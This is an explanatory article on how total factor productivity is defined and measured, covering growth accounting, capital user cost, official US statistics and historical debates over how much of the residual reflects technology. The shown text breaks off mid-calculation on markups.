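# Total Factor Productivity: How It Is Measured and How Its Growth Is Attributed to Technology and Intangible Capital

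## What is total factor productivity?

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the amount an economy, industry or firm produces per unit of combined labour and capital. TFP growth is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not account for. Statistical agencies publish it to show how much growth comes from using labour and capital better rather than using more of them. Much of the debate over what computers, software and artificial intelligence have done for the economy is about how to calculate TFP growth.

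Suppose a bakery with ten people and five ovens makes 1,000 loaves a day, and the owner wants to make 2,000. She could open an identical shop with ten more people and five more ovens, which would double both inputs and output and leave output per person and per oven unchanged. Or she could make 2,000 loaves with the people and ovens she already has, perhaps by using a dough that rises faster and a schedule that never leaves an oven empty. Output would then double with no increase in inputs.

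TFP is a simple division:

TFP = output ÷ combined inputs

The second shop raises both output and inputs from 1 to 2, so TFP stays at 1. The better method raises output to 2 while inputs stay at 1, so TFP doubles. The distinction matters because the second shop requires someone to pay for the ovens and ten people to leave whatever they were doing before. Real firms and countries nearly always grow in both ways at once, so telling the two apart requires a calculation.

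### Output, capital and prices

Say the bakery sells its loaves at $4 each and takes in $4,000 a day, which economists call its gross output. It spends $1,600 of this on flour, electricity and other inputs that it uses up. The remaining $2,400 is its value added, of which $1,800 goes to wages and $600 to whoever owns the ovens and the shop. To get a total for a whole country, statisticians add up value added, because adding up gross output would count the flour twice, once in the mill's sales and again in the bakery's.

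Capital means the lasting things used in production, such as a bakery's ovens, building, delivery van and ordering software. Investment is spending that adds to capital, so it includes buying an oven that will last ten years but not flour that will be used up by evening. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the official American TFP figures, distinguishes 90 types of asset in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), from buildings and machines to land, inventories, software and research, and leaves out financial assets. It measures labour by hours worked, grouping workers by age, education and sex and giving more weight to the hours of groups that earn more.

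Price changes can hide a productivity gain when output is measured in dollars. Suppose the bakery has found its better method and makes 2,000 loaves a day with the same staff and ovens. Its flour and power now cost $3,200. Rival bakers copy the method, and competition pushes the price of a loaf down to $2.80. The bakery takes in $5,600, pays out $3,200 and has $2,400 left, the same as before, even though the town has twice as much bread.

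To see the change, a statistician needs a deflator, a price index that converts spending in current money into real quantities. At the old price of $4, the 2,000 loaves are worth $8,000. Subtracting the cost of flour and power, whose prices have not changed, leaves real value added of $4,800, double the original figure. The same holds for a whole economy, as Hulten (2001) explains in *Total Factor Productivity*, a history of the measure. In current money, the value of what a country produces always equals the income that its labour and capital earn. If output doubles while inputs stay the same, the two are no longer equal when both are valued at fixed prices, and the gap between them is the change in productivity. An error in the deflator therefore causes an error in measured TFP.

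### Why output per hour can rise when TFP does not

In news reports, "productivity" usually means labour productivity, which is real output per hour worked. Calculating it takes only two numbers, and it is directly linked to living standards, but it is a poor guide to whether a firm has found a better way of working.

Suppose the baker keeps her ten people on the same hours but doubles the ovens from five to ten, and production rises to 1,250 loaves. Output per hour is up by 25 per cent. To find TFP, she has to combine people and ovens into one measure of input, usually by weighting each by its share of income. Wages are three-quarters of the bakery's value added, so labour gets a weight of three-quarters and capital a weight of one-quarter. Doubling capital alone therefore raises combined input by 25 per cent, the same as output, so TFP has not changed. If the extra ovens crowd the kitchen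 and production reaches only 1,200 loaves, output per hour is still up by 20 per cent, but TFP has fallen by 4 per cent.

| | People | Ovens | Loaves a day | Output per hour (start = 1) | Combined inputs (start = 1) | TFP (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second identical shop | 20 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Better method | 10 | 5 | 2,000 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
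| More ovens, 1,250 loaves | 10 | 10 | 1,250 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| More ovens, 1,200 loaves | 10 | 10 | 1,200 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 0.96 |

Something like the last row happened in the United States in 2016. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Expanding BLS Data on Total Factor Productivity* (2021), output per hour in private business outside farming rose 0.4 per cent that year while TFP fell 0.4 per cent. More capital per hour and a changing mix of workers accounted for the difference. The OECD's handbook *Measuring Productivity* (2001) warns that people easily mistake labour productivity for technical change, or for the abilities and effort of individual workers.

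Over longer periods the two measures tend to rise together, though at different speeds. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US output per hour grew by 2.0 per cent a year from 1987 to 2025. Growth in capital per hour contributed 0.9 percentage points of that, the changing mix of workers 0.3 and TFP 0.9 (the parts add to more than the total because of rounding). Total output grew faster, by 2.9 per cent a year, because total hours worked also rose. TFP growth was therefore a little under half of the growth in output per hour, but less than a third of the growth in output. People who cite the share of growth "due to productivity" often don't say which of the two they mean.

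The two measures are also published on different schedules. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *News Releases* page for November 2026, output per hour outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of the year. The agency calculates TFP only once a year, and its latest figure shows growth of 0.8 per cent in 2025. So the official figures cannot yet show how much of the third-quarter growth came from TFP and how much from new equipment.

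### A measure of ignorance

The idea of total factor productivity is older than the official statistics. Griliches (1996), in *The Discovery of the Residual*, traces it to a 1937 paper by the economist Morris Copeland, and Hulten credits George Stigler with the first calculation, in 1947. The idea became famous a decade later, when two economists using long runs of American data found that labour and capital explained surprisingly little of the growth in output.

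The first was Moses Abramovitz, whose *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870* (1956) compared the decade 1869–78 with 1944–53. Over those 75 years, net output per head (output after allowing for the wearing out of capital) roughly quadrupled. Hours worked per head fell slightly, because a shorter working week outweighed the larger share of people in the labour force. Capital per head about tripled. Abramovitz gave labour three times the weight of capital and found that combined inputs per head had risen by only about 14 per cent. Output per unit of input had therefore risen by about 250 per cent, which accounted for almost all of the rise in output per head.

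Because economists knew little about why productivity rises, Abramovitz treated the size of the unexplained part as "some sort of measure of our ignorance about the causes of economic growth" rather than as proof of technology's contribution. He also saw it as a sign of where economists should look next.

Robert Solow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached a similar result in his 1957 paper *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*, using a method described in the next section. In the private non-farm economy of the United States, output per hour about doubled between 1909 and 1949, from 62 cents to $1.275 in 1939 prices. Solow estimated that the economy of 1949 could produce 81 per cent more from the same inputs than the economy of 1909. Dividing $1.275 by 1.81 gives about 70 cents, which is what an hour would have produced with the capital of 1949 but the productivity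 of 1909. More capital per hour thus accounted for about 8 cents of the 65-cent increase, or one eighth. Solow attributed the other seven-eighths to "technical change", by which he meant anything that alters how much given inputs can produce, including better education of workers.

Economists call this leftover part the residual, and it is still the usual estimate of TFP growth. Later work has given several reasons not to attribute it to technology alone.

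Some of the gap between Solow's seven-eighths and the modern American figure of a little under half comes from differences in measurement. Solow measured labour in plain hours, so any gain from a better-educated workforce ended up in the residual. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts changes in the mix of workers as a change in labour input. Moving the 0.3 points it attributes to those changes back into TFP would raise TFP from 0.9 to 1.2 points out of 2.0, or about 60 per cent. The agency also includes software and research in capital, which Solow's data did not. The residual tends to shrink as statisticians measure more inputs, even if the economy has not changed.

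Total factor productivity (TFP) is also called multifactor productivity (MFP). The OECD prefers MFP in its manual because the term signals "a certain modesty" about whether anyone can capture every input. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also used MFP until November 2021, when it switched to TFP. The data and methods stayed the same, according to its notice, *Total Factor Productivity replacing Multifactor Productivity terminology*. The agency explained that most other countries already used TFP, that more people searched the web for it, and that staff wanted to stop having to answer how the two differed.

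### What the analyst has to decide

Calculating TFP requires deciding what to count as output and what to count as inputs. Martin and Riley (2023) point out in *Productivity measurement* that studies differ considerably on this, sometimes enough to change their conclusions. Suppose the bakery pays a programmer $50,000 for scheduling software that it will use for five years. If the accountant records the fee as a running cost, like flour, the software never appears among the inputs, and the extra loaves it makes possible look like TFP growth. If the accountant records the fee as investment, the software counts as capital, like the ovens, and some of the extra loaves are attributed to it. Abramovitz had earlier argued that the usual definition of investment was too narrow, because the underlying idea covers "any use of resources which helps increase our output in future periods", which would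 include health, training and research. Martin and Riley list data, brands, management systems and the natural environment among the kinds of capital that TFP calculations often miss.

Measured productivity also depends on how output is defined. If the bakery starts buying ready-made dough and lets two workers go, it sells as many loaves as before with fewer hours of work, so gross output per hour jumps even though nobody has become better at baking. Value added per hour changes much less, because the cost of the dough reduces the numerator while losing the two workers' hours reduces the denominator.

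The analyst then has to put prices on everything, and even a reasonable choice of prices can change the answer a lot. Abramovitz's 14 per cent rise in inputs per head comes from weighting labour and capital by their relative earnings in the 1920s. With the relative earnings of the 1870s, when capital was more expensive compared with an hour of work, the same hours and capital give a rise of 44 per cent, and the rise in productivity drops from 250 per cent to 175. Abramovitz thought the lower figure overstated the effect of the switch, since output would probably also have grown faster if valued in 1870s prices. Productivity rises much more than inputs either way, but a change of this size would matter far more in an argument over a few tenths of a percentage point a year.

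Changes in quality make pricing even harder. Suppose a new oven costs the same as the old model and bakes twice as fast. If the statistician's deflator accounts for the improvement, the new oven counts as two old ones, and the extra bread is attributed to more capital. If the deflator misses the improvement, the new oven counts as one, and the bakery's TFP rises. The OECD calls such improvements embodied technical change because they are built into the equipment. It notes that with well-made price indices, they are counted in capital input, and only disembodied technical change affects TFP. A technology can therefore transform an industry without raising its TFP.

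TFP alone cannot show how much growth to credit to a particular technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that capital in the form of information processing equipment, which includes computers, communications gear and some medical instruments, added 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in US output per hour from 1987 to 2024. Software, which the agency groups here with films, books and music, added another 0.2. An analyst could therefore put the contribution of computers at either 0.3 or 0.5 points, depending on whether software is included. Neither figure includes TFP growth at the firms that built the computers.

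## How is total factor productivity calculated?

In the bakery examples, labour had a weight of three-quarters and capital a weight of one-quarter because those were their shares of the bakery's value added. An income share measures how much of the value added is paid to an input, but calculating TFP requires knowing how much output rises when that input rises. Growth accounting, the method Solow used in 1957, relies on an argument that the two numbers are the same in a competitive economy.

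### The growth accounting equation

The argument starts from a production function, an equation for how much output a given amount of capital and labour can produce:

Y = A × F(K, L)

Here Y is real value added, K is capital services, L is labour input and A is the level of TFP. If A rises by 2 per cent, the same capital and labour produce 2 per cent more. When everything changes by small amounts,

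growth of Y = growth of A + eK × growth of K + eL × growth of L

The terms eK and eL are the output elasticities of capital and labour. Each is the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1 per cent. A firm's accounts do not record these elasticities, but under two assumptions they equal quantities that an accountant can observe.

One is that firms buy labour and capital in competitive markets and keep buying until the last unit only just pays for itself. The baker employs ten people at $180 a day each and has value added of $2,400. If she has stopped hiring at the right point, one more person would add about $180 of value added. Labour would then rise by 10 per cent and value added by 7.5 per cent, so the elasticity is 0.75. That is also the wage share, $1,800 out of $2,400. In symbols, with w for the wage and P for the price of output, another hour of work adds w/P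 of output, so

eL = (w/P) × (L/Y) = wL/PY = labour's share of income

The same reasoning applies to capital, with a yearly rent in place of the wage.

The other assumption is constant returns to scale: doubling both inputs doubles output. The two elasticities then add up to one, and paying each input for what it adds uses up all the income. A statistician can therefore treat everything that does not go to labour as capital's share. Writing s for that share and rearranging gives the residual:

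TFP growth = growth of Y − s × growth of K − (1 − s) × growth of L

If firms have market power, or if large firms produce more cheaply than small ones, income shares no longer equal output elasticities, so using the shares in their place makes measured TFP inaccurate.

Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches show in *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (1967) that TFP growth can also be calculated from prices alone, as growth in input prices minus growth in the output price. When the bakery doubled its production, its people and ovens earned the same $2,400 a day as before, while the price of a unit of value added halved. Input prices therefore doubled relative to the output price, which matches the doubling of TFP.

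### Weights that change every year

Income shares drift, so the analyst must decide which year's shares to use. The Törnqvist index takes the average of two adjacent years:

growth of combined inputs = ½(s₁ + s₂) × growth of K + [1 − ½(s₁ + s₂)] × growth of L

where s₁ and s₂ are capital's shares in the first and second year, and growth is the change in the natural logarithm. Suppose capital grows by 10 per cent and labour by 2 per cent while capital's share rises from 25 to 35 per cent. The first year's shares give input growth of 4.0 per cent and the second year's give 4.8. The Törnqvist index gives 4.4.

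The Bureau of Labor Statistics repeats this calculation for each pair of years and links the results into a chain, so its weights never get far out of date. Abramovitz applied one set of weights to 75 years and got quite different results depending on whether he based the weights on earnings from the 1870s or the 1920s.

### Labour input

The agency gets its data on hours mainly from a monthly survey of employers, which reports the hours they pay for. The agency subtracts paid time off, adds unpaid overtime from a household survey, and includes the self-employed and unpaid workers in family businesses. It then sorts the hours by age, education and sex, and weights the growth of each group's hours by its share of the total wage bill. The justification is again that pay reflects what an extra hour adds to output.

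Suppose trainees earn $20 an hour and experienced staff earn $40, and each group works 50 hours a week in total. The trainees receive a third of the wage bill. The next year trainees work 45 hours and experienced staff work 55. Total hours are unchanged, but labour input has risen by about 3.3 per cent, because the 10 per cent increase in experienced staff's hours has twice the weight of the 10 per cent fall in trainees' hours. Economists use the term "labour composition" for the difference between growth in labour input and growth in hours.

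This number is small and steady in most years, averaging 0.5 per cent a year in the United States from 2019 to 2025. But it jumped to 2.8 per cent in 2020, because businesses laid off mainly younger and less educated workers, and fell by 0.8 per cent in 2021 as those workers returned. An analyst who counted only hours would have mistaken part of that swing for a change in TFP.

The method's accuracy depends on how closely pay reflects output. If employers pay women less than men for the same work, a shift towards female employment looks like a fall in the quality of labour. Measured labour input is then too low and measured TFP growth too high.

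### Capital stocks

Capital is harder to measure than labour because most firms own their machines and buildings, so there are no rental records for them. If firms rented all these assets, an economist could record machine hours and rents in the same way as working hours and wages. Jorgenson and Griliches describe the series of inferences that replaces the missing records, starting from spending on new assets, the one thing statisticians do observe.

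They first divide that spending by a deflator to get real investment, I. They then add up past investment, less what has worn out or become obsolete. This is the perpetual inventory method:

stock this year = (1 − δ) × stock last year + I

The depreciation rate, δ, is the fraction of the stock that disappears each year. Suppose a publisher spends $100,000 a year on software that depreciates at 33 per cent. Its stock is $100,000 after the first year, $167,000 after the second and about $212,000 after the third. It levels off at around $300,000, where each year's purchases just replace that year's depreciation. Spending the same amount each year on buildings that depreciate at 3 per cent would eventually build a stock of more than $3.3 million.

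### User cost

The publisher now has a stock of buildings and a stock of software, and adding their dollar values together would be a mistake. A purchase price reflects all the work that an asset will do over its life, whereas a productivity calculation needs the work it does this year. The right weight is the rent that the asset would have to earn in a year to be worth owning, its user cost. Leaving tax aside, Jorgenson and Griliches give it as

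user cost = q × (r + δ − π)

where q is the price of the asset, r is the rate of return that its owner needs on the money tied up in it, δ is depreciation and π is the rate at which the asset's price is rising. The following rates are illustrative:

| Cents a year for each dollar of the asset | Building | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Return on the money tied up (r) | 7 | 7 |
| Depreciation (δ) | 3 | 33 |
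| Less price rise (π) | −2 | +2 |
| **User cost** | **8** | **42** |

The building's price rises by 2 per cent a year, which reduces the rent it must earn, while the software's price falls by 2 per cent, which increases the rent the software must earn. A dollar of software must earn 42 cents this year to be worth buying, because so much of it will be gone by next year. A dollar of software stock therefore counts for about five times as much in capital input as a dollar of building.

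Say the publisher's building is worth $3 million and its software $500,000. Software makes up only 14 per cent of the value of the publisher's assets, but it accounts for $210,000 of their $450,000 annual user cost, or 47 per cent. If the software stock grows by 10 per cent and the building stays as it is, capital grows by 1.4 per cent when the assets are weighted by value and by 4.7 per cent when they are weighted by user cost.

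Tax changes each part of the formula. With u for the tax rate on profits, Jorgenson and Griliches's full version is

user cost = q × [(1 − uv) × r + (1 − uw) × δ − (1 − ux) × π] ÷ (1 − u)

where v, w and x are the fractions of the return, of depreciation and of price gains that enter the tax calculation. With a 25 per cent tax, full deduction of depreciation and no allowance for the other two, the user cost rises to about 9.7 cents for the building and 45 cents for the software.

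The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes this calculation for each of its asset types in each of 61 industry groups. The weights help explain why intellectual property, mostly software and research, accounted for 1.6 percentage points of the 2.7 per cent growth in capital input in 2024. Equipment accounted for only 0.5 percentage points.

### Two ways to find the rate of return

Depreciation rates and asset prices come from data on particular assets, but the rate of return, r, must be obtained separately. The Bureau of Labor Statistics infers it from profits, as Jorgenson and Griliches did. It finds the return at which the user costs of all an industry's assets add up to the income left after paying labour. The alternative is to use a rate from financial markets, such as the yield on corporate bonds with an allowance for risk.

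Suppose the publisher has value added of $1.2 million and pays $750,000 in wages, leaving $450,000. Its total user cost equals $450,000 at a return of 7 per cent, so 7 per cent is the inferred rate, and capital's share of value added is 37.5 per cent. If investors in the market would accept 4 per cent, the user cost falls to 5 cents per dollar of building and 39 cents per dollar of software, or $345,000 in all. The other $105,000 is pure profit, perhaps from a bestseller that no rival can copy, and does not count as a cost of capital.

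| | Return inferred from profits | Return taken from markets |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of return | 7% | 4% |
| Total user cost | $450,000 | $345,000 |
| Pure profit | none | $105,000 |
| Capital's share of total cost | 37.5% | 31.5% |
| Software's share of capital services | 47% | 57% |

If capital grows by 5 per cent and labour by 1 per cent, combined inputs grow by 2.5 per cent with the first set of weights and about 2.3 per cent with the second, so TFP growth is about 0.2 percentage points higher with the market rate. Software's larger share of capital would also raise measured capital growth if the software stock were growing faster than the building stock.

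Inferring the return ensures that the costs of labour and capital add up to value added, but it treats any monopoly profit as a payment for capital. It can also produce implausible numbers. The after-tax return that Jorgenson and Griliches inferred for the American private economy was 9.5 per cent in 1950, 24.2 per cent in 1951 and 7.8 per cent in 1954. Using a market rate avoids these jumps and does not assume that pure profit is zero, but the analyst has to choose the rate and the allowance for risk.

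### The official American figures for 2025

In the American private economy outside farming, output grew by 2.6 per cent in 2025, capital input by 2.7 per cent and labour input by 1.1 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts growth in combined inputs at 1.7 per cent and TFP growth at 0.8 per cent.

Its news release does not list capital's share, but a reader can recover it. If the share is s, then

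2.7 × s + 1.1 × (1 − s) = 1.7

which gives s = 0.6 ÷ 1.6 = 0.375. The figures are all rounded to one decimal place, so the true share could lie anywhere between about 0.31 and 0.44, but a value near 0.37 also fits the agency's other figures for the year.

Subtracting 1.7 from 2.6 gives TFP growth of 0.9 per cent rather than the published 0.8 because the figures are rounded. If output grew by 2.56 per cent and inputs by 1.74 per cent, for example, they would round to 2.6 and 1.7, but TFP growth would be 0.82 per cent, which rounds to 0.8.

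To explain output per hour instead of output, subtract the growth of hours from both sides of the growth accounting equation. Because the weights add up to one, the result is

growth of output per hour = TFP growth + s × growth of capital per hour + (1 − s) × growth of labour composition

| Private business outside farming, 2025 | Growth, per cent | Weight | Contribution, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
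| Capital per hour | 2.3 | 0.375 | 0.9 |
| Labour composition | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.4 |
| TFP | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| **Output per hour** | **2.2** | | **2.2** |

The three contributions add up to 2.1, again because of rounding. The agency calls the first row capital intensity, and many economists call its growth capital deepening. More than half of the rise in output per hour came from additional capital and a changing workforce.

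### How far the first estimate can move

The 2025 figures are preliminary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has data on only six broad types of asset for that year, such as equipment, structures and intellectual property, but uses 90 types for earlier years. Assets within a broad type can grow at very different rates. Within intellectual property, the stock of software grew by 9.6 per cent in 2024, research by 6.3 per cent and artistic works such as films and books by 0.9 per cent. An estimate that treats them as one asset cannot give the fast-growing ones their own user costs.

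BLS has twice raised its estimate of 2024 TFP growth in private business, including farms, first from 1.3 to 1.5 per cent in *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) and then to 1.6 per cent in March 2026.

| Growth in 2024, per cent | First published, March 2025 | Revised, December 2025 | Published in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Capital input | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
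| Labour input | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **TFP** | **1.3** | **1.5** | **1.6** |

The agency attributed the December revision to updated source data, including new national accounts and new figures for hours. In March, BLS (2026) revised hours worked again, with the largest changes in 2024 and 2025. No single revision looks large, but they all raised TFP because output was revised up and both inputs were revised down. A revision of 0.3 percentage points to the 2025 estimate would put it at either 0.5 or 1.1 per cent, a wide range for anyone looking for the first signs of a new technology.

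### Value added or gross output

The headline American figures compare value added with capital and labour. For a single industry, economists often compare gross output with capital, labour and intermediate inputs such as materials, energy and bought-in services. Gollop and Jorgenson, for example, built an index of this kind for each American industry from 1947 to 1973. The equation gains a third input, M, and the weights become shares of gross output:

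TFP growth = growth of gross output − sK × growth of K − sL × growth of L − sM × growth of M

The two versions give different growth rates for the same improvement. Suppose the bakery wastes less dough and gets 1,030 loaves instead of 1,000 from the same flour, power, people and ovens. Gross output rises from $4,000 to $4,120, so TFP on a gross-output basis rises by 3 per cent. Value added rises from $2,400 to $2,520, so TFP on a value-added basis rises by 5 per cent. The gain is $120 in both cases, but value added is a smaller base. For small changes, TFP growth on a value-added basis equals TFP growth on a gross-output basis multiplied by the ratio of gross output to value added, here 4,000 ÷ 2,400.

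The gap between the two measures is widest in industries where purchased inputs make up most of the value of sales. A car assembler whose value added is a fifth of its sales would have TFP growth of 5 per cent measured by value added, but 1 per cent measured by gross output. Gross output better measures how efficiently the plant turns all its inputs into cars, including any savings on materials. For a whole country, value added is the natural choice because it avoids double counting.

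### Can better measurement eliminate the residual?

Jorgenson and Griliches tested whether correctly measuring output and inputs would make TFP growth almost disappear. They started with a conventional estimate for the American private economy from 1945 to 1965, in which output grew by 3.49 per cent a year and TFP by 1.60 per cent. They then made five corrections, one after another.

| Correction | TFP growth afterwards, per cent a year |
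|---|---|
| Conventional estimate | 1.60 |
| Combine inputs, and outputs, with changing weights | 1.49 |
| Replace the price indices for investment goods | 1.41 |
| Allow for how intensively firms use labour and capital | 0.96 |
| Weight capital by user cost | 0.58 |
| Weight labour by pay at each level of schooling | 0.10 |

By the end, growth in inputs accounted for 96.7 per cent of growth in output, up from 52.4 per cent at the start.

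One clear error they found was in the official deflator for new buildings, which followed the cost of materials and construction wages and so missed any improvement in builders' efficiency. The deflator rose by 50 per cent between 1947 and 1959, while an index based largely on the prices of finished structures rose by 26 per cent. Correcting the deflator had only a small effect on TFP, because cheaper investment goods raise measured output as well as measured capital.

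The correction for intensity of use lowered TFP growth by 0.45 points, nearly as much as the 0.48 points from the correction for schooling. Jorgenson and Griliches used the electricity consumed by factory motors to estimate how many hours a year machines ran, and multiplied the capital stock by the result. In their view, little growth is free, because people mostly pay to acquire knowledge, as they do for other capital. They did not conclude that new knowledge was unimportant.

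Edward Denison, an economist at the Brookings Institution, examined the estimates line by line in *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis* (1969). He had estimated that productivity contributed 1.37 percentage points a year to American growth in 1950–62, while Jorgenson and Griliches's series gave 0.30 for the same years. The adjustment for machine hours accounted for more than half of the gap, 0.58 points, and differences in the definition of output accounted for almost none of it.

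Denison thought the data did not justify that use. The trend for the early years ran from 1939, when the economy was still depressed, to 1954, so part of it reflected recovery. Jorgenson and Griliches had also applied a trend for electric motors in factories to every kind of capital, including land.

His deeper objection was that longer machine hours need not mean more capital input. Two industries might each have $1 million of equipment earning 10 per cent a year, with one running its machines for 120 hours a week and the other for 40. If $500,000 of equipment moves from the second industry to the first and still earns 10 per cent, the total contribution of equipment stays at $200,000 a year. But total machine hours rise by a quarter, so Jorgenson and Griliches would have recorded 25 per cent more equipment input.

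Denison also objected that they had counted sales taxes and other indirect taxes as income from capital, which raised capital's share from 29.2 to 36.2 per cent. Because capital was growing faster than labour, the larger share raised measured input growth and lowered measured TFP growth. He saw no reason to deflate industrial machinery, much of it made to order, with a price index for mass-produced consumer goods such as televisions.

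Jorgenson and Griliches accepted most of the criticism of the machine-hours adjustment. In a reply published by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis in 1972, they limited the adjustment to business buildings and equipment and used annual data, which cut its effect from 0.58 to 0.11 percentage points. Together with their other revisions, this raised their estimate of TFP growth for 1950–62 from 0.3 to about 1.0 per cent a year, which was still below Denison's figure but much closer to it than to zero.

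How to measure capital remained in dispute, as BEA's *100 Years, the Centennial of the Survey of Current Business* (2021) recounts. Jorgenson and Griliches assumed that an asset loses a constant fraction of its usefulness each year, so that its value and its services fall at the same rate. They accused Denison of inconsistency for using one pattern to calculate depreciation and another to measure capital input. Denison replied that the two patterns ought to differ. A light bulb that stays equally bright until it fails loses value every month because it has fewer months left, but it still gives the same light. Jorgenson and Griliches agreed that other patterns were possible, but insisted that analysts had to derive both depreciation and capital input from the same one.

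Most of the 1967 paper's method is still used, although its original result did not hold up. Fernald notes in *Dale W. Jorgenson*, an intellectual biography, that official statistics in many countries, including the United States, now use Jorgenson's methods. The Bureau of Labor Statistics weights hours by pay and capital by user cost, much as the 1967 paper proposed, but it calculates capital input from stocks without adjusting for machine hours. Measured this way, American TFP has still grown by 0.9 per cent a year since 1987.

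By 1972 Jorgenson and Griliches thought it "probably impossible" to account for all growth within the existing conventions of national accounting. They proposed widening those conventions to treat education and research as investment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since added research to its measure of the capital stock, but it still counts education only through the pay of educated workers.

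## Does the residual measure technology?

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' technical notes, TFP combines the effects of technological change, greater efficiency, returns to scale, the movement of resources and "other factors", so it does not measure technology alone. Economists have tried to separate these influences by dropping the assumptions behind the growth accounting equation one at a time and working out what enters the residual when each fails.

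### How hard people and machines work

The equation uses recorded hours and capital stocks on the assumption that they move in line with the work people and machines actually do, but in a recession they don't. Fernald (2014), in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity*, gives the usual reasons, which are that firms keep skilled workers they will need later, even with little for them to do, and stop paying people extra to run machines at night. Output then falls by more than recorded inputs, so TFP appears to fall. In the recovery, the same people and machines get busier, and TFP appears to jump.

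Jorgenson and Griliches tried to correct for this with electricity use, which does not measure how hard people work. Basu, Fernald and Kimball use hours per worker instead in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (2004, final version 2006). They start from a firm that needs more output quickly. Hiring people and installing machines takes time, but the firm can ask its staff to work longer or harder, or run its machines for more of the day. All three cost money, and a firm that wants to keep costs down will not push one to the limit while ignoring the others. Longer hours therefore tend to come with greater effort. They also tend to come with longer machine time, because once overtime has made an extra hour of work expensive, a night shift at premium pay becomes worth considering.

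Statisticians record hours per worker but not effort or, in most industries, machine time. If the three move together, the one on record can stand in for the other two:

growth of output = γ × growth of measured inputs + β × growth of hours per worker + growth of technology

γ is the percentage by which output rises when all inputs rise by 1 per cent, and β measures how strongly effort and machine time respond to changes in hours per worker. Hours per worker appear twice because measured labour input already includes them.

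Suppose demand for bread falls for a year and then recovers. The baker keeps all ten people but cuts their hours by 4 per cent. They also work 4 per cent less hard, and the ovens run for 4 per cent less of the day. Labour has a weight of three-quarters, so measured inputs fall by 3 per cent. The unrecorded drop in effort and oven time lowers output by another 4 per cent, while improvements to the dough add 1 per cent to output each year.

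| Growth, per cent | Recession year | Recovery year |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per worker | −4 | +4 |
| Measured inputs | −3 | +3 |
| Unrecorded effort and oven time | −4 | +4 |
| Technology | +1 | +1 |
| Output | −6 | +8 |
| **Measured TFP** | **−3** | **+5** |
| **TFP adjusted for utilisation** | **+1** | **+1** |

Measured TFP swings by eight points from one year to the next, although the dough improves at a steady rate. The errors cancel over the two years together, so the correction makes no difference.

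Basu and colleagues estimated γ and β from data on 29 American industries from 1949 to 1996. A simple regression would mislead, because better technology may change how much labour and capital firms use. They relied instead on the changes in inputs that followed oil price rises, shifts in defence spending and surprises in monetary policy, none of which should affect firms' technology. Their corrected series also allows for returns to scale and for movements of resources between industries. Its standard deviation is 1.5 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for TFP growth, so the corrections remove nearly half of the variance.

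The correction also changes the timing. TFP usually rises in booms, but the corrected series tends to grow fastest when hours worked are growing slowly or falling (the correlation is −0.48). In the year that technology improves, firms cut hours and effort, and TFP rises by less than technology does. Output hardly changes that year, then grows strongly over the next two. Basu and colleagues think the most likely reason is that firms are slow to cut their prices, so they sell about as much as before and need fewer inputs to make it. Jordi Galí had found a similar result with a different statistical method, but other economists who changed one detail of that method found that hours rise when technology improves.

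Fernald applies the utilisation part of this work to quarterly data at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. For each industry, he multiplies the estimated β by the latest growth in hours per worker. He first filters out movements in hours that last longer than eight years, so that a gradual change in the working week is not counted as a change in effort. A weighted sum across industries gives the change in utilisation for the business sector, which he subtracts from TFP growth to get the adjusted figure. Before this subtraction, the annual growth rates of his series have a correlation of 0.97 with the official ones.

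The quarterly series does not correct for returns to scale, markups or the movement of resources, because the industry data for those corrections come out only once a year, after a long delay. So Fernald calls it utilisation-adjusted TFP rather than technology. Economists use this series to look for early signs of an effect from AI.

Fernald and Wang (2016), in *Why Has the Cyclicality of Productivity Changed?*, find that American TFP has moved much less closely with hours worked since the mid-1980s, mainly because firms vary effort and machine time less than they used to. A cyclical correction based on the earlier link between hours and effort could be too large or too small if that link has also changed.

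### Returns to scale

If a bakery that doubles its staff and ovens can make 2.2 times as much bread, expansion alone will raise its TFP. With γ equal to 1.1, a 10 per cent increase in inputs raises output by about 11 per cent, so the equation leaves a residual of about 1 per cent even if the bakery's methods haven't improved.

Hulten describes a study by Ingmar Prucha and Ishaq Nadiri of the American electrical machinery industry, where TFP grew by 1.99 per cent a year from 1960 to 1980. Prucha and Nadiri attributed 42 per cent of that growth to economies of scale, 35 per cent (about 0.7 percentage points a year) to technical innovation and 21 per cent to the costs of adjusting inputs, with 2 per cent left unexplained.

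Electrical machinery was probably not typical. Across the 29 industries that Basu and colleagues studied, the median γ is 1.00. The median is 1.07 for makers of durable goods, 0.89 for other manufacturers and 1.10 outside manufacturing. The overall median rises to 1.12 when they leave hours per worker out of the equation, so some of the apparent economies of scale come from people working harder when orders increase.

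### Prices above marginal cost

Income shares equal output elasticities only if firms sell at marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. In *The Relation between Price and Marginal Cost in U.S. Industry* (1988), Robert Hall worked out what happens when firms charge more than that.

Suppose a translation agency pays its translators $80 a page, charges clients $100 and uses almost no capital. Labour's share of revenue is 80 per cent, but if the translators work 10 per cent more hours, they translate 10 per cent more pages, so the true elasticity of output with respect to labour is 1, not 0.8. The share understates the elasticity because the agency keeps $20 of every $100 that a translator's work brings in. An analyst can recover the elasticity by multiplying the share by the ratio of price to marginal cost, which here gives 0.8 × 100/80 = 1.

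Now a big client arrives, and both hours and pages rise by 10 per cent. The equation gives

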